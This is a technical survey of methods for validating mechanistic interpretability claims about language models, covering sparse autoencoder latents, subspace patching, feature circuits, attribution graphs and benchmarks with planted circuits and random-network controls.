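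Two SAEBench tests measure whether latents keep concepts separate. In targeted probe perturbation, the researcher trains a probe for each of several classes, ablates the latents most important to one class, and checks that only that class's probe gets worse. In spurious correlation removal, the researcher trains a classifier that picks up a misleading pattern, such as a link between gender and profession, and checks whether ablating a few latents removes that pattern. Both tests measure the effect on a classifier that the researcher trained, so the model itself may not use those concepts even if the latents separate them.

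To show that the model uses a latent, the researcher has to ablate it and measure the model's own output on a task that needs the property. The researcher should keep the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, as Chanin and colleagues did, because removing it could also change the output. Absorption can make this test misleading too. The "starts with S" latent is already at zero on the word "short", so ablating it there has no effect, even though the model can identify the first letter.

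### Patching along a direction

Researchers can also search for a direction by its effect on the output, without an SAE. Distributed alignment search trains a direction *v* so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. If *h* is the activation in the run that the researcher changes and *h′* the activation in the other run, the patched activation is:

h + (h′·v − h·v) v

The dot products measure how far each activation extends along *v*, so the patch changes only the component of *h* along *v*. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can produce the intended answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

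Their toy network takes a number *x* and computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x). It outputs 2 times the second value plus the third, so the output always equals *x*. The first value has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so only the third carries the signal. Suppose a researcher patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along a direction that combines the first two values equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched the third value. This happens because the first value differs between the runs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the second value, which is zero in every normal run.

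Real MLP blocks have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, a block turns 3,072 hidden values into 768 output values, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names in the IOI task, information that the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers. They looked in the MLP block of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had not found important, and in the residual stream after that layer. In the table, a drop of 100% means the average logit difference between the names falls to about zero.

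| What they patched | Drop in logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its ineffective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

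Removing the part of the MLP direction that can't affect the output eliminated most of the direction's effect, when it should have made no difference. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect, as expected of a real signal.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that this check would also rule out good directions. They take the toy network's direction for the third value, which everyone agrees carries the signal, and remove its ineffective part. Patching with what remains gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, but only because the shortened vector isn't rescaled. Makelov and colleagues define patching with a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling, so the check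 doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network. The objection to the check therefore stands, but for a different reason than the one Wu, Geiger and colleagues give.

Wu and colleagues also regard a switch in 4.2% of answers as a failed search. They note that the logit difference can halve with almost no practical effect, for example when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true of a model that was nearly undecided, but the average difference here was about 3.5, so halving it reduces the odds in favour of the correct name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that three such components together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues' strongest criticism is of a separate experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same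 pair. Such a direction may only return one stored answer, so it needs testing on new examples.

The two groups' measurements largely agree. Wu and colleagues also found almost no information about name order in the MLP block, and a success rate of about 70% for a direction in the residual stream. They traced most of the name-order information to the attention heads in layer 8. The effect in the MLP block, whatever one calls it, doesn't support a claim that the block normally carries this information.

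The preprint *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effect of each direction with that of patching the whole component at the same place. In the MLP block, the direction has an effect of 46.7% and the whole component has an effect of −8%, which is a clear warning sign. The residual stream direction also has a larger effect than the whole, 140.7% against 123.6%, but other experiments support that direction. A larger effect is therefore a reason to investigate a direction rather than reject it.

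It also helps to check whether the patched activation could occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls an activation divergent if it lies outside the range that the model produces for the intended class of input. Some divergence is harmless because it doesn't affect later layers, but some activates hidden pathways. In the toy network, a second value of 2 is clearly divergent, because normal runs only produce 0. The same check is useful when someone raises an SAE latent far above its normal strength.

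### The same feature in another SAE

All these error rates are for one latent in one SAE. An SAE trained with a different random seed will learn partly different latents, so testing the claim that "the model has a feature for dogs" requires a way to match latents across SAEs. Peng and colleagues tried two criteria for a match. One requires the latents' decoder directions to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and the other requires their activations on the same texts to have a correlation of at least 0.7.

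About 70% of the latents in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents, when compared by direction. When compared by activation, 60% had a match for one embedding model and 66% for the other. For SAEs trained on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of directions matched. For principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions, at most 15% matched, and usually about 1%. Latents that fire on more texts were more likely to persist. Peng and colleagues explain this by assuming that the model has a fixed set of basic features, and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common.

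The results show that many latents don't depend on the size of the SAE or on one dataset. But directions that match at a cosine of 0.7 are still about 45 degrees apart. Absorption is another reason to compare activations. In Chanin and colleagues' toy experiment, the general latent had a perfect decoder direction but failed to fire whenever the specific feature was present. A latent in another SAE could have the same direction without these gaps. Finding a latent in several SAEs also doesn't prove that the model uses the feature, since SAEs trained in similar ways may share biases, and SAEs find latents even in networks with random weights.

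### A protocol for one feature

To test the claim that latent 4,012 represents references to dogs, a researcher could proceed as follows (the numbers are again invented).

1. **Fix the claim.** Write a rule that lets someone label a word without seeing the activation. Decide whether "hot dog" and "wolf" count, what kinds of text the claim covers, and how strong an activation counts as firing.
2. **Measure precision.** Sample activations from every band of strength in natural text, have people label them without seeing the strength, and weight each band by its size. The table of 10,000 activations gives 58%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 64%.
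3. **Measure recall.** Collect references to dogs without using the latent, including rare breeds, other languages and indirect references. If the latent fires on 280 of 400, recall is 70%, with an interval of about 65% to 75%. Report it for each kind of reference as well, since the average depends on the mix.
4. **Sort the misses.** Train a probe on other examples and apply it to the 400. Suppose it recognises 380, including all 280 on which the latent fires. In the 120 misses, the probe then also fails on 20. If ablation shows that specific latents such as "poodle" supply the property in 70 of the remaining 100, the absorption rate is 70/380, or 18%. The other 30 are unexplained.
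5. **Repair the claim and test it again.** If a few specific latents account for most of the misses, count the group as firing when any member fires. Measure both rates for the group on new text, because each added latent can also add false positives.
6. **Test the causal role.** Ablate the latent or group on a task that requires knowing that the text is about a dog, and on tasks that don't. Compare the damage with that from ablating other latents that fire equally often and equally strongly.
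7. **Repeat with another SAE.** Choose its best latent on one set of labelled examples and measure both rates on another. Then check whether the two latents miss the same references.

The reported claim might then read: "On English web text, latent 4,012 fires on 70% of references to dogs, and 58% of its activations are on references to dogs."

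## Circuits built from learned features and the part they leave unexplained

One attention head can do several jobs, so a circuit made of heads often doesn't show what information passes between them. Researchers can build the circuit from latents instead. Each node is a latent at one token position, and each edge measures how strongly one latent affects another. Such a circuit is easier to read, but it can be incomplete in a new way, because no dictionary reconstructs a model's activations perfectly and a search over latents can't find what the dictionary missed.

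### The error term

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, keep track of the missing part by writing each activation as an exact sum:

x = x̂ + ε

The SAE reconstructs the activation *x* as x̂, and the error ε is the vector left over when x̂ is subtracted from *x*. The circuit includes this error as another node. In the SAEs used for Pythia-70M, the errors made up between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations.

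A small error can have a large effect. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, 9 and 3, and the SAE reproduces the 9 with a few clearly labelled latents but misses the 3. The error is only 3² / (9² + 3²) = 10% of the activation's squared length. But if later layers compute a third of the first number plus all of the second, the result is 3 + 3 = 6, and half of it comes from the error. A diagram of the latents would look tidy but omit half of the effect. A faithfulness test wouldn't reveal the omission if the error were left in place during the test.

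Marks and colleagues therefore scored their circuits both with and without the error nodes. The task was to match a verb to its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They estimated each node's effect from gradients, kept the nodes above a threshold, and replaced the others with averages. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. They acknowledge that this comparison puts the neurons at a disadvantage, because a single error node can carry a whole vector. Removing the residual stream errors severely damaged performance and lowered the best score a circuit could reach with any number of latents. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less harm.

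In the complement test, ablating a few latents was enough to eliminate the model's performance, even with every error node in place. The errors therefore can't do the task alone, though the latents do it poorly without the residual stream errors.

The circuit interpreted in detail has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. Its two pathways for finding whether the subject is singular or plural may well be real, but most of the model's performance depends on nodes outside the circuit.

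### Latents that the search leaves out

A circuit can also omit latents that the dictionary does contain. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, applied the same method to garden-path sentences, which at first suggest the wrong reading. "The guitarist knew the song" can end with a full stop, meaning that he knew the song, or continue with "was", as in "The guitarist knew the song was too long". For "After the politician signed the bill", the choice is between a comma and "was".

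| Beginning of the sentence | Faithfulness, Pythia-70M | Faithfulness, Gemma-2-2b |
|---|---|---|
| "The guitarist knew the song" | 0.20 (155 latents) | 0.07 |
| "After the politician signed the bill" | 3.48 (65 latents) | 0.23 |

Three of the four scores are far below 1, even though Hanna and Mueller kept all the latents in the earliest layers, and the fourth, 3.48, is far above it. They infer that the circuits lack many important latents. In follow-up tests, getting close to 1 took many hundreds of latents in Pythia and thousands in Gemma, too many to label by hand. They attribute the score of 3.48 to missing latents that favour the garden-path reading. Averaging a separate ratio for each sentence may also have raised that score, because a few extreme sentences can dominate the average.

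The labeled latents in Pythia appear to belong in the circuit. Turning up the latents that detect subjects, turning off those that detect objects, and making a similar change to those for clause endings reversed the model's preference on the politician sentences. Changing random latents had no such effect. This supports the paper's claim that the model uses these latents to choose a reading, though the paper doesn't claim to have found the full mechanism.

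### Attribution graphs and their scores

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, introduced a different kind of latent circuit built with transcoders, which predict an MLP block's output from its input through a sparse set of latents. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting these latents for all the MLP blocks gives a replacement model. The largest one for an 18-layer model had 10 million latents and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.

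To study one prompt, researchers add the reconstruction errors back and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. The output then matches the original exactly, but this is not evidence for the explanation, because the errors make up any difference. The resulting attribution graph has nodes for tokens, active latents, errors and possible outputs. The strength of an edge from a latent is the latent's activation multiplied by a weight that is fixed for that prompt. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so researchers cannot trace an effect back past them.

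Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on errors. Both take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence along paths of every length is:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt's tokens through latents without starting at an error. The completeness score is more lenient. It takes the share of each node's inputs that don't come from errors and averages it over the nodes, weighted by their influence on the output:

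replacement = Σ B(output, token)

completeness = Σ w(n) × [1 − e(n)] / Σ w(n)

Here *w(n)* is node *n*'s influence on the output, *e(n)* is the share of its inputs that comes from errors, and the output itself has a weight of 1. (This completeness score has little to do with the completeness test of Wang and colleagues.)

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from a latent L and 20% from an error node, and L gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8 ≈ 0.67.

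For a prompt that the model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder, so 39% of the influence on the output still starts at an error. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78. The large difference in replacement probably comes mostly from path length. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If the chance of avoiding an error at each step equals the completeness score, the replacement scores should be about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40. The cross-layer graph has fewer steps where an error can enter, but each step is hardly better explained.

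Neither score measures net effects. If one error adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, they cancel, but both still count as influence. The scores also depend on how much of the graph the researcher keeps. Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs to the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence and count the pruned nodes as errors. For one acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. Their simplified diagrams leave out even more. The researchers chose not to score these diagrams because they often omit dull but necessary parts, such as "this is a math problem" latents.

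Published scores may also measure different things. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) counts only latents that its method has sorted into labelled groups. A forum post on the same work, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, reports scores of about 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness on two circuits about capital cities. These scores aren't directly comparable with those for an unpruned graph.

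### What the graphs omit even without errors

Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". An induction head finds "Sally" because it followed the earlier "Aunt", but the attribution graph omits this step and only connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B without explaining how the model recognised 1945 as correct. High replacement and completeness scores don't rule out this omission, because attention patterns aren't nodes and so can't lower either score.

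The graphs also leave out inactive latents, although their inactivity can help explain the model's output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" latents that other latents suppress when the model recognises a name. To explain why it answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that the "can't answer" latents would otherwise have been active. Ameisen and colleagues found these latents by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

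Ameisen and colleagues suggest explaining attention through pairs of latents, one at the token that attends and one at the token that receives attention, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of latents. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) extends the graphs to conversations of up to six turns, using latents that summarise a whole turn. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts them to an image-generating model and gives MLP error and truncation error separate nodes, which show how much each contributes.

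### Latents near the threshold

An intervention can also activate a latent that was missing from the graph because it was just below the threshold. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026, preprint) studies this in SAEs that score every latent, keep the *k* highest positive scores, and set the rest to zero.

Suppose *k* is 2 and three latents score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. An intervention in an earlier layer changes the scores to 5.0, 2.8 and 3.0. No score moves by more than 0.2, but the second latent's activation drops from 3.0 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 3.0. A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts that the second latent falls to 2.8 and the third stays at 0. Li measures the ratio of the prediction's error to the true change. Here the ratio is 0.97, only slightly better than the 1 that results from predicting no change.

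Such switches are common. Across five pairs of public SAEs for small Pythia models, setting one latent to zero changed the selection in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. Reducing a latent by a tenth changed the selection in about a fifth to a quarter of cases. In an SAE that keeps every positive score, where activations grow smoothly from zero, latents that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change.

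Li's remedy is to add the predicted change to every latent's score, including those of inactive latents, and then select the top *k* again. For one pair of SAEs, this reduced the median relative error from 0.739 to 0.121. Across the five pairs, 80% to 90% of the latents it predicted would enter the top *k* did, and it found 82% to 92% of those that entered. Choosing the latents closest to the threshold was less accurate. On one pair, it was right only 43% of the time, even when Li supplied the correct number of entering latents, compared with 85% for the new method. The new method is less useful for large interventions, and when Li removed all 16 active latents, it did slightly worse than the standard graph.

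Better predictions of the latents did not lead to better predictions of the model's output. Li put the predicted activations back into the model on a verb agreement task. The average error in the predicted change in logit difference was 0.285 with the new method, 0.146 with the standard graph and 0.237 when predicting no change. When one latent replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction jumps by more than the model's own activation does. The error term changes too and cancels the excess, but Li's test held it at its old value. Researchers therefore can't safely treat the error term as fixed while they change the latents.

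The output test covers one task and one pair of SAEs, and Li did not test cross-layer transcoders. The transcoders' latents also switch on at a threshold, so similar jumps are possible, but they may be more or less frequent than in the SAEs. A researcher who only wants to know what one intervention does can avoid the problem by running the model again, which gives the exact answer and was faster for the 48 interventions that Li timed on a GPU.

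### The right output by a different route

A graph without any errors could still describe the wrong mechanism. Suppose two signals, *u* and *v*, are always equal in the training text. The MLP block computes its output from *u*, but the transcoder learns to use *v*. The transcoder's output is always right, yet the graph includes a signal the model doesn't use and omits the one it does. Comparing outputs can't reveal the difference, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out in general terms, but changing *u* alone would. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to build a similar check into training, called Jacobian matching, which penalises differences between the derivatives of the model and the transcoder. Here, the derivatives with respect to *u* and *v* are 1 and 0 for the model but 0 and 1 for the transcoder.

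Low reconstruction error is weak evidence that the mechanism is right. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which uses a model with known features, a transcoder had a normalised error of only 0.01, but its output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones. An SAE did worse on both measures, at 0.038 and 0.465.

A stricter test runs the substitute in place of the original layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that transcoders reconstructed single layers about as well as simplified sets of the model's own neurons, but matched the full model's output much less closely. The neuron sets had an advantage because they were also trained to match the output. Replacing only some layers can expose a substitute whose later layers correct the mistakes of earlier ones. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), removing one part of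 the training objective kept hidden-state error low but made the output much worse when only some layers were replaced.

The most direct test is to change a latent in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues alter its activation, insert the resulting change into the original model's MLP outputs over a range of layers, and run the later layers. If the graph shows that latent A excites B and B excites C, they suppress A and check whether C falls. The effect on C is the real test, because B is almost guaranteed to fall when the direct edge from A to B uses the same fixed attention patterns and weights as the experiment.

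The results were encouraging but imprecise. On the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should likewise have given 92, but the answer was 91. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both the original model and the version with errors added back, the changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. Larger dictionaries were, if anything, slightly worse on this test, even though they reconstruct activations better.

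The tests in their case studies are also easier to pass than these comparisons. They usually changed whole groups of latents, often pushed them to negative values rather than zero, and reported the range of layers with the largest effect. A stricter test would fix the latents, strength and layers in advance, predict the size of each resulting change, and include latents that, according to the graph, should not respond. The experiments also hold attention fixed, so they need repeating with attention free to change before they can support a claim about the model's normal behaviour.

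## Checking the tests on networks whose contents are known

A circuit may pass a completeness test because nothing is missing, or because the test can't detect what is missing. In an ordinary trained model, the two cases look the same. Researchers can tell them apart by running the test on a network whose contents they know. A positive control is a network with a known circuit or known features, which a good method should find, while a negative control lacks the mechanism in question, so a good method should find nothing.

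The most direct way to use a positive control is to damage a correct claim on purpose. In a hypothetical example, the true circuit has 10 edges. Deleting each edge in turn gives 10 circuits with one omission each, and adding each of 20 irrelevant edges in turn gives 20 circuits with one spurious edge each. If the completeness test rejects 6 of the 10 circuits with omissions, it misses 40% of single omissions. If the minimality test rejects 19 of the 20 circuits with spurious edges, it misses 5% of single additions. The undamaged circuit should pass both tests. The two synthetic circuits that Shi and colleagues tested passed all their tests, but this doesn't show that the tests would have rejected a wrong circuit.

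### Planting a circuit

Tracr builds a transformer directly from a program. The researcher writes the program in RASP, a small language in which each operation corresponds to something that an attention head or an MLP block can do. For the model that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x", the steps are roughly these:

1. The program marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks up to the current position.
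2. Tracr gives each variable, such as the position or the mark, its own directions in the residual stream, so that no two variables overlap.
3. It converts each operation into weights. An MLP block computes the marks, and a head in the next layer averages them by attending equally to every position so far.
4. It assembles these parts into a transformer and leaves the remaining weights at zero.

The program therefore determines which edges carry information, and no training takes place. The drawback is that the weights look nothing like those of a trained network. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, addresses this by training transformers to follow a chosen circuit. The researcher assigns each step of a program to a component of a new transformer, then trains the transformer to meet three conditions at once:

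- Its output matches the program's output.
- Patching an assigned component from another input has the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the program. If the input is "x a", for example, the answer at the second position is 1/2. Replacing the marks with those from "a a" changes the program's answer to 0, so patching the component that computes the marks must change the transformer's answer to 0 as well.
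- Patching a component with no assigned step leaves the output unchanged.

Gradient descent then sets the weights, as in an ordinary model, but the researcher still knows which components do what. This knowledge is slightly less certain than with Tracr, because training meets the conditions only approximately and the conditions apply to whole components. An unplanned connection between two assigned components could therefore still carry some information.

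### Missed and spurious edges

When the circuit is known, a researcher can count the spurious and missed edges in a claim. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, a June 2026 preprint, adds the two counts to get a total error. It introduces CircuitLasso, which predicts each component's activation from those of earlier components and sets weak connections to zero, without ablation. The preprint compares this method with EAP and EAP-IG on the 16 main synthetic cases in InterpBench, which have between 2 and 8 true edges each, 53 in total and an average of 3.3 per case.

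| Method | Edges claimed per case | Spurious per case | Missed per case | Missed edges as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 1.9 | 0.44 | 1.90 | 81% |
| EAP-IG | 2.2 | 0.54 | 1.65 | 75% |
| EAP | 1.9 | 0.85 | 2.23 | 72% |

Across all the cases, about three quarters of the edges that CircuitLasso and EAP-IG returned were correct, but CircuitLasso found 43% of the true edges and EAP-IG found 50%. Omissions are therefore likely to be the more common error in circuits like these. According to the preprint, spurious edges are the more serious problem in practice, but that depends on what the circuit is for. Missing a route is worse for someone who wants to disable a behaviour.

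The high share of missed edges also depends on how many edges each method kept. For any claim:

missed − spurious = true edges − claimed edges

A method that claims fewer edges than the true circuit has must therefore miss more true edges than it adds spurious ones, however good its ranking is. All three methods claimed too few edges. The next table shows the effect of the cutoff on an invented ranking of edges for a circuit with 10 true edges.

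| Edges kept | Correct | Spurious | Missed | Missed edges as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 20 | 9 | 11 | 1 | 8% |

The preprint reports one set of counts for each method and does not show how they change with the cutoff. A lower cutoff would have recovered some missed edges but also added more spurious ones, so the figures of 81%, 75% and 72% are poor evidence that the methods generally tend to omit edges.

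The total error is also a weak measure for circuits this small. Claiming no edges would give an average error of 3.3, close to EAP's 3.1. On two of the 16 cases, all three methods did worse than claiming no edges. All of CircuitLasso's spurious edges were in those two cases. In all nine cases with two true edges, EAP-IG found exactly one of them and added no spurious ones. This regularity suggests a shared cause, perhaps one type of edge that the method scores too low, so the nine misses may not be independent evidence.

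CircuitLasso's low rate of spurious edges may not hold in ordinary models, because the method relies on activations that vary together. When the researchers applied it to SAE latents in GPT-2 small, it linked a latent for hunger and thirst to a later one for words ending in "-self". They call this a spurious correlation and suspect that the two often occur in the same sentences.

### Ranking edges without a cutoff

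The AUROC doesn't require a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0.5. But a ranking with a high AUROC can still produce a useless circuit. If a network has 1,000 edges, 10 of them true, and 50 false edges rank above all the true ones, the AUROC is 940/990, or about 0.95, but a circuit made from the top 50 edges contains no true ones.

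Mueller and colleagues trained a model with a known circuit for IOI and scored methods on it by AUROC. For ordinary models, there is no true circuit to compare with, so MIB measures behaviour instead. For some of the methods, the table compares the AUROC with one of MIB's two scores, the distance from the model (the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so lower is better).

| Method | AUROC, known IOI circuit | Distance from the model, IOI in GPT-2 small |
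|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP with averages | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| EAP with values from a paired prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, activation version | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Exact patching, which EAP approximates, gave the circuits closest to GPT-2 small, but it ranked the edges of the known circuit worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.28 (chance is 0.5). Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few prompts, or that testing edges one at a time gives a wrong estimate of their joint effect. Using too few prompts would normally push the AUROC towards 0.5, so it is unlikely to fully explain the low score.

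The two columns show that a good behaviour score can't replace a test on a known circuit. They come from different networks, though, so they don't prove that exact patching found the wrong edges in GPT-2 small. The behaviour tests also replaced ablated values with those from a paired prompt, which favours methods that search the same way. The AUROC comes from only one model, on which even random rankings averaged 0.44, so a gap of a few hundredths between methods means little.

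The distance is also a poor measure of how well a method finds small circuits. The area is calculated over the proportion of edges kept, from 0 to 1, so circuits with less than 10% of the edges account for only a tenth of the range. If a method's circuits did nothing with up to 2% of the edges but matched the model perfectly from 5% upwards, its distance would be about 0.03, the same as EAP-IG's, even though researchers usually want circuits with around 1% of the edges.

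In the benchmark's first results, from April 2025, another version of EAP-IG did best on average across four types of task and four models of up to 8 billion parameters. On IOI in Llama-3.1 8B, its distance rounded to 0.00. On the hardest science questions, its distance was 0.22, compared with 0.18 for plain EAP and 0.74 for random circuits. Newer methods include the one by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that came much closer to the intact model than MAttr did.

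MIB's second track tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds a stated variable, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. If the method has found the right part, replacing it with the same part from another question should change the answer as the variable predicts. In Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers, this worked in 79% of cases with a direction from distributed alignment search, 56% with selected neurons and 48% with selected SAE latents, compared with 43% when the whole activation was replaced. For the carried digit in two-digit addition, every method scored between 30% and 33%, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance level. Without knowing how the model adds, we can't tell whether the methods missed the carried digit or the model doesn't use one.

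### Agreement with a hand-found circuit

Agreement with a hand-found circuit is a weaker standard than agreement with a known one. A method that perfectly reproduces the IOI circuit also reproduces its omissions. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), which introduced EAP-IG, shows that overlap with even a good reference circuit isn't a good measure.

One reason is that overlap counts every part equally. On a task that requires a verb to match its subject, EAP's circuits in GPT-2 small were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. The other methods gave a high score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, which is essential for this task. A circuit without that edge could share 99 of 100 edges with the reference and still do nothing. EAP also selected many heads without selecting any of their inputs. Once Hanna and colleagues removed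 these heads, the circuits of 100 and 200 edges had no edges left.

Another reason is that overlap is the same in both directions, while faithfulness isn't. Hanna and colleagues ran circuits on each other's tasks, including naming a country from its capital and naming the category of a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds. The Jaccard index of these two circuits' nodes was 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit was much larger, which probably explains the difference.

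Node overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 across all pairs of tasks. Very low overlap reliably predicted low faithfulness, and very high overlap reliably predicted high faithfulness, but moderate overlap predicted little. Overlap is still useful for detecting a search that has failed badly.

### Planted features

For SAEs, researchers can plant features by generating the activations themselves. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. For each sample, a program selects the active features and sets their strengths, then multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds the results. About 34 features are active at once. Because there are far more features than dimensions, the directions must overlap.

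The planted features also have some of the relationships that cause trouble in language models. Two thirds of them belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Features that share a parent cannot be active at the same time, and some features tend to occur together.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, matched each latent to the feature with the most similar direction, and measured how well it detected that feature. The best design, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an average F1 of about 0.88, so its average precision and average recall must each have been at least 0.79. Allowing more active latents raised recall and lowered precision, the same trade-off Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma Scope. Supervised probes reached a precision of 0.98, a recall of 0.97 and an F1 of 0.97,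 so the activations contained enough information to detect the features more accurately than the SAEs did.

These F1 scores are averaged over latents, so they leave out the largest group of omissions, the features that have no latent. An SAE with 4,096 latents can match at most a quarter of the 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately used fewer latents than features because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has latents. The probes covered only the 4,096 most common features, so their scores aren't exactly comparable to those of the SAEs.

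The benchmark also showed a failure that can't be seen from reconstruction scores alone. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one after another, reconstructed the activations best but detected the planted features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better but their F1 fell, apparently because they had learned to exploit the accidental overlap between the features' directions.

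Every feature in the synthetic data is a direction by construction, as SAEs assume. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE design that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work in a language model, and that the SAEs, not the assumption, are therefore at fault. The first claim is convincing, but the second holds only for the synthetic data. Features in a real model might not be directions, which would add a second cause of error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features to plant or how much they should overlap.

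### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotional situations, because it did not correct for the number of tests. In a hypothetical analysis of 10,000 locations, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about ten would look significant even if none responded to the photographs.

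*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a more serious form. Its proposed control is to run the whole analysis again on networks with the same architecture but random weights. The p-value is then:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

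The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, an older language model, using 100 random versions of the model. Probes for whether a film review is positive or negative did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random models at any layer. The trained model's advantage grew in later layers, so a larger experiment might detect a difference there. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than probes on the random models only in the middle layers.

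### What methods find in random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites similar findings for other methods. Heap and colleagues found SAE latents that looked interpretable in transformers with random weights. Exhaustive searches of toy networks found many incompatible explanations, including for random networks. Sutter and colleagues showed that methods for matching a network to an algorithm can succeed on random networks.

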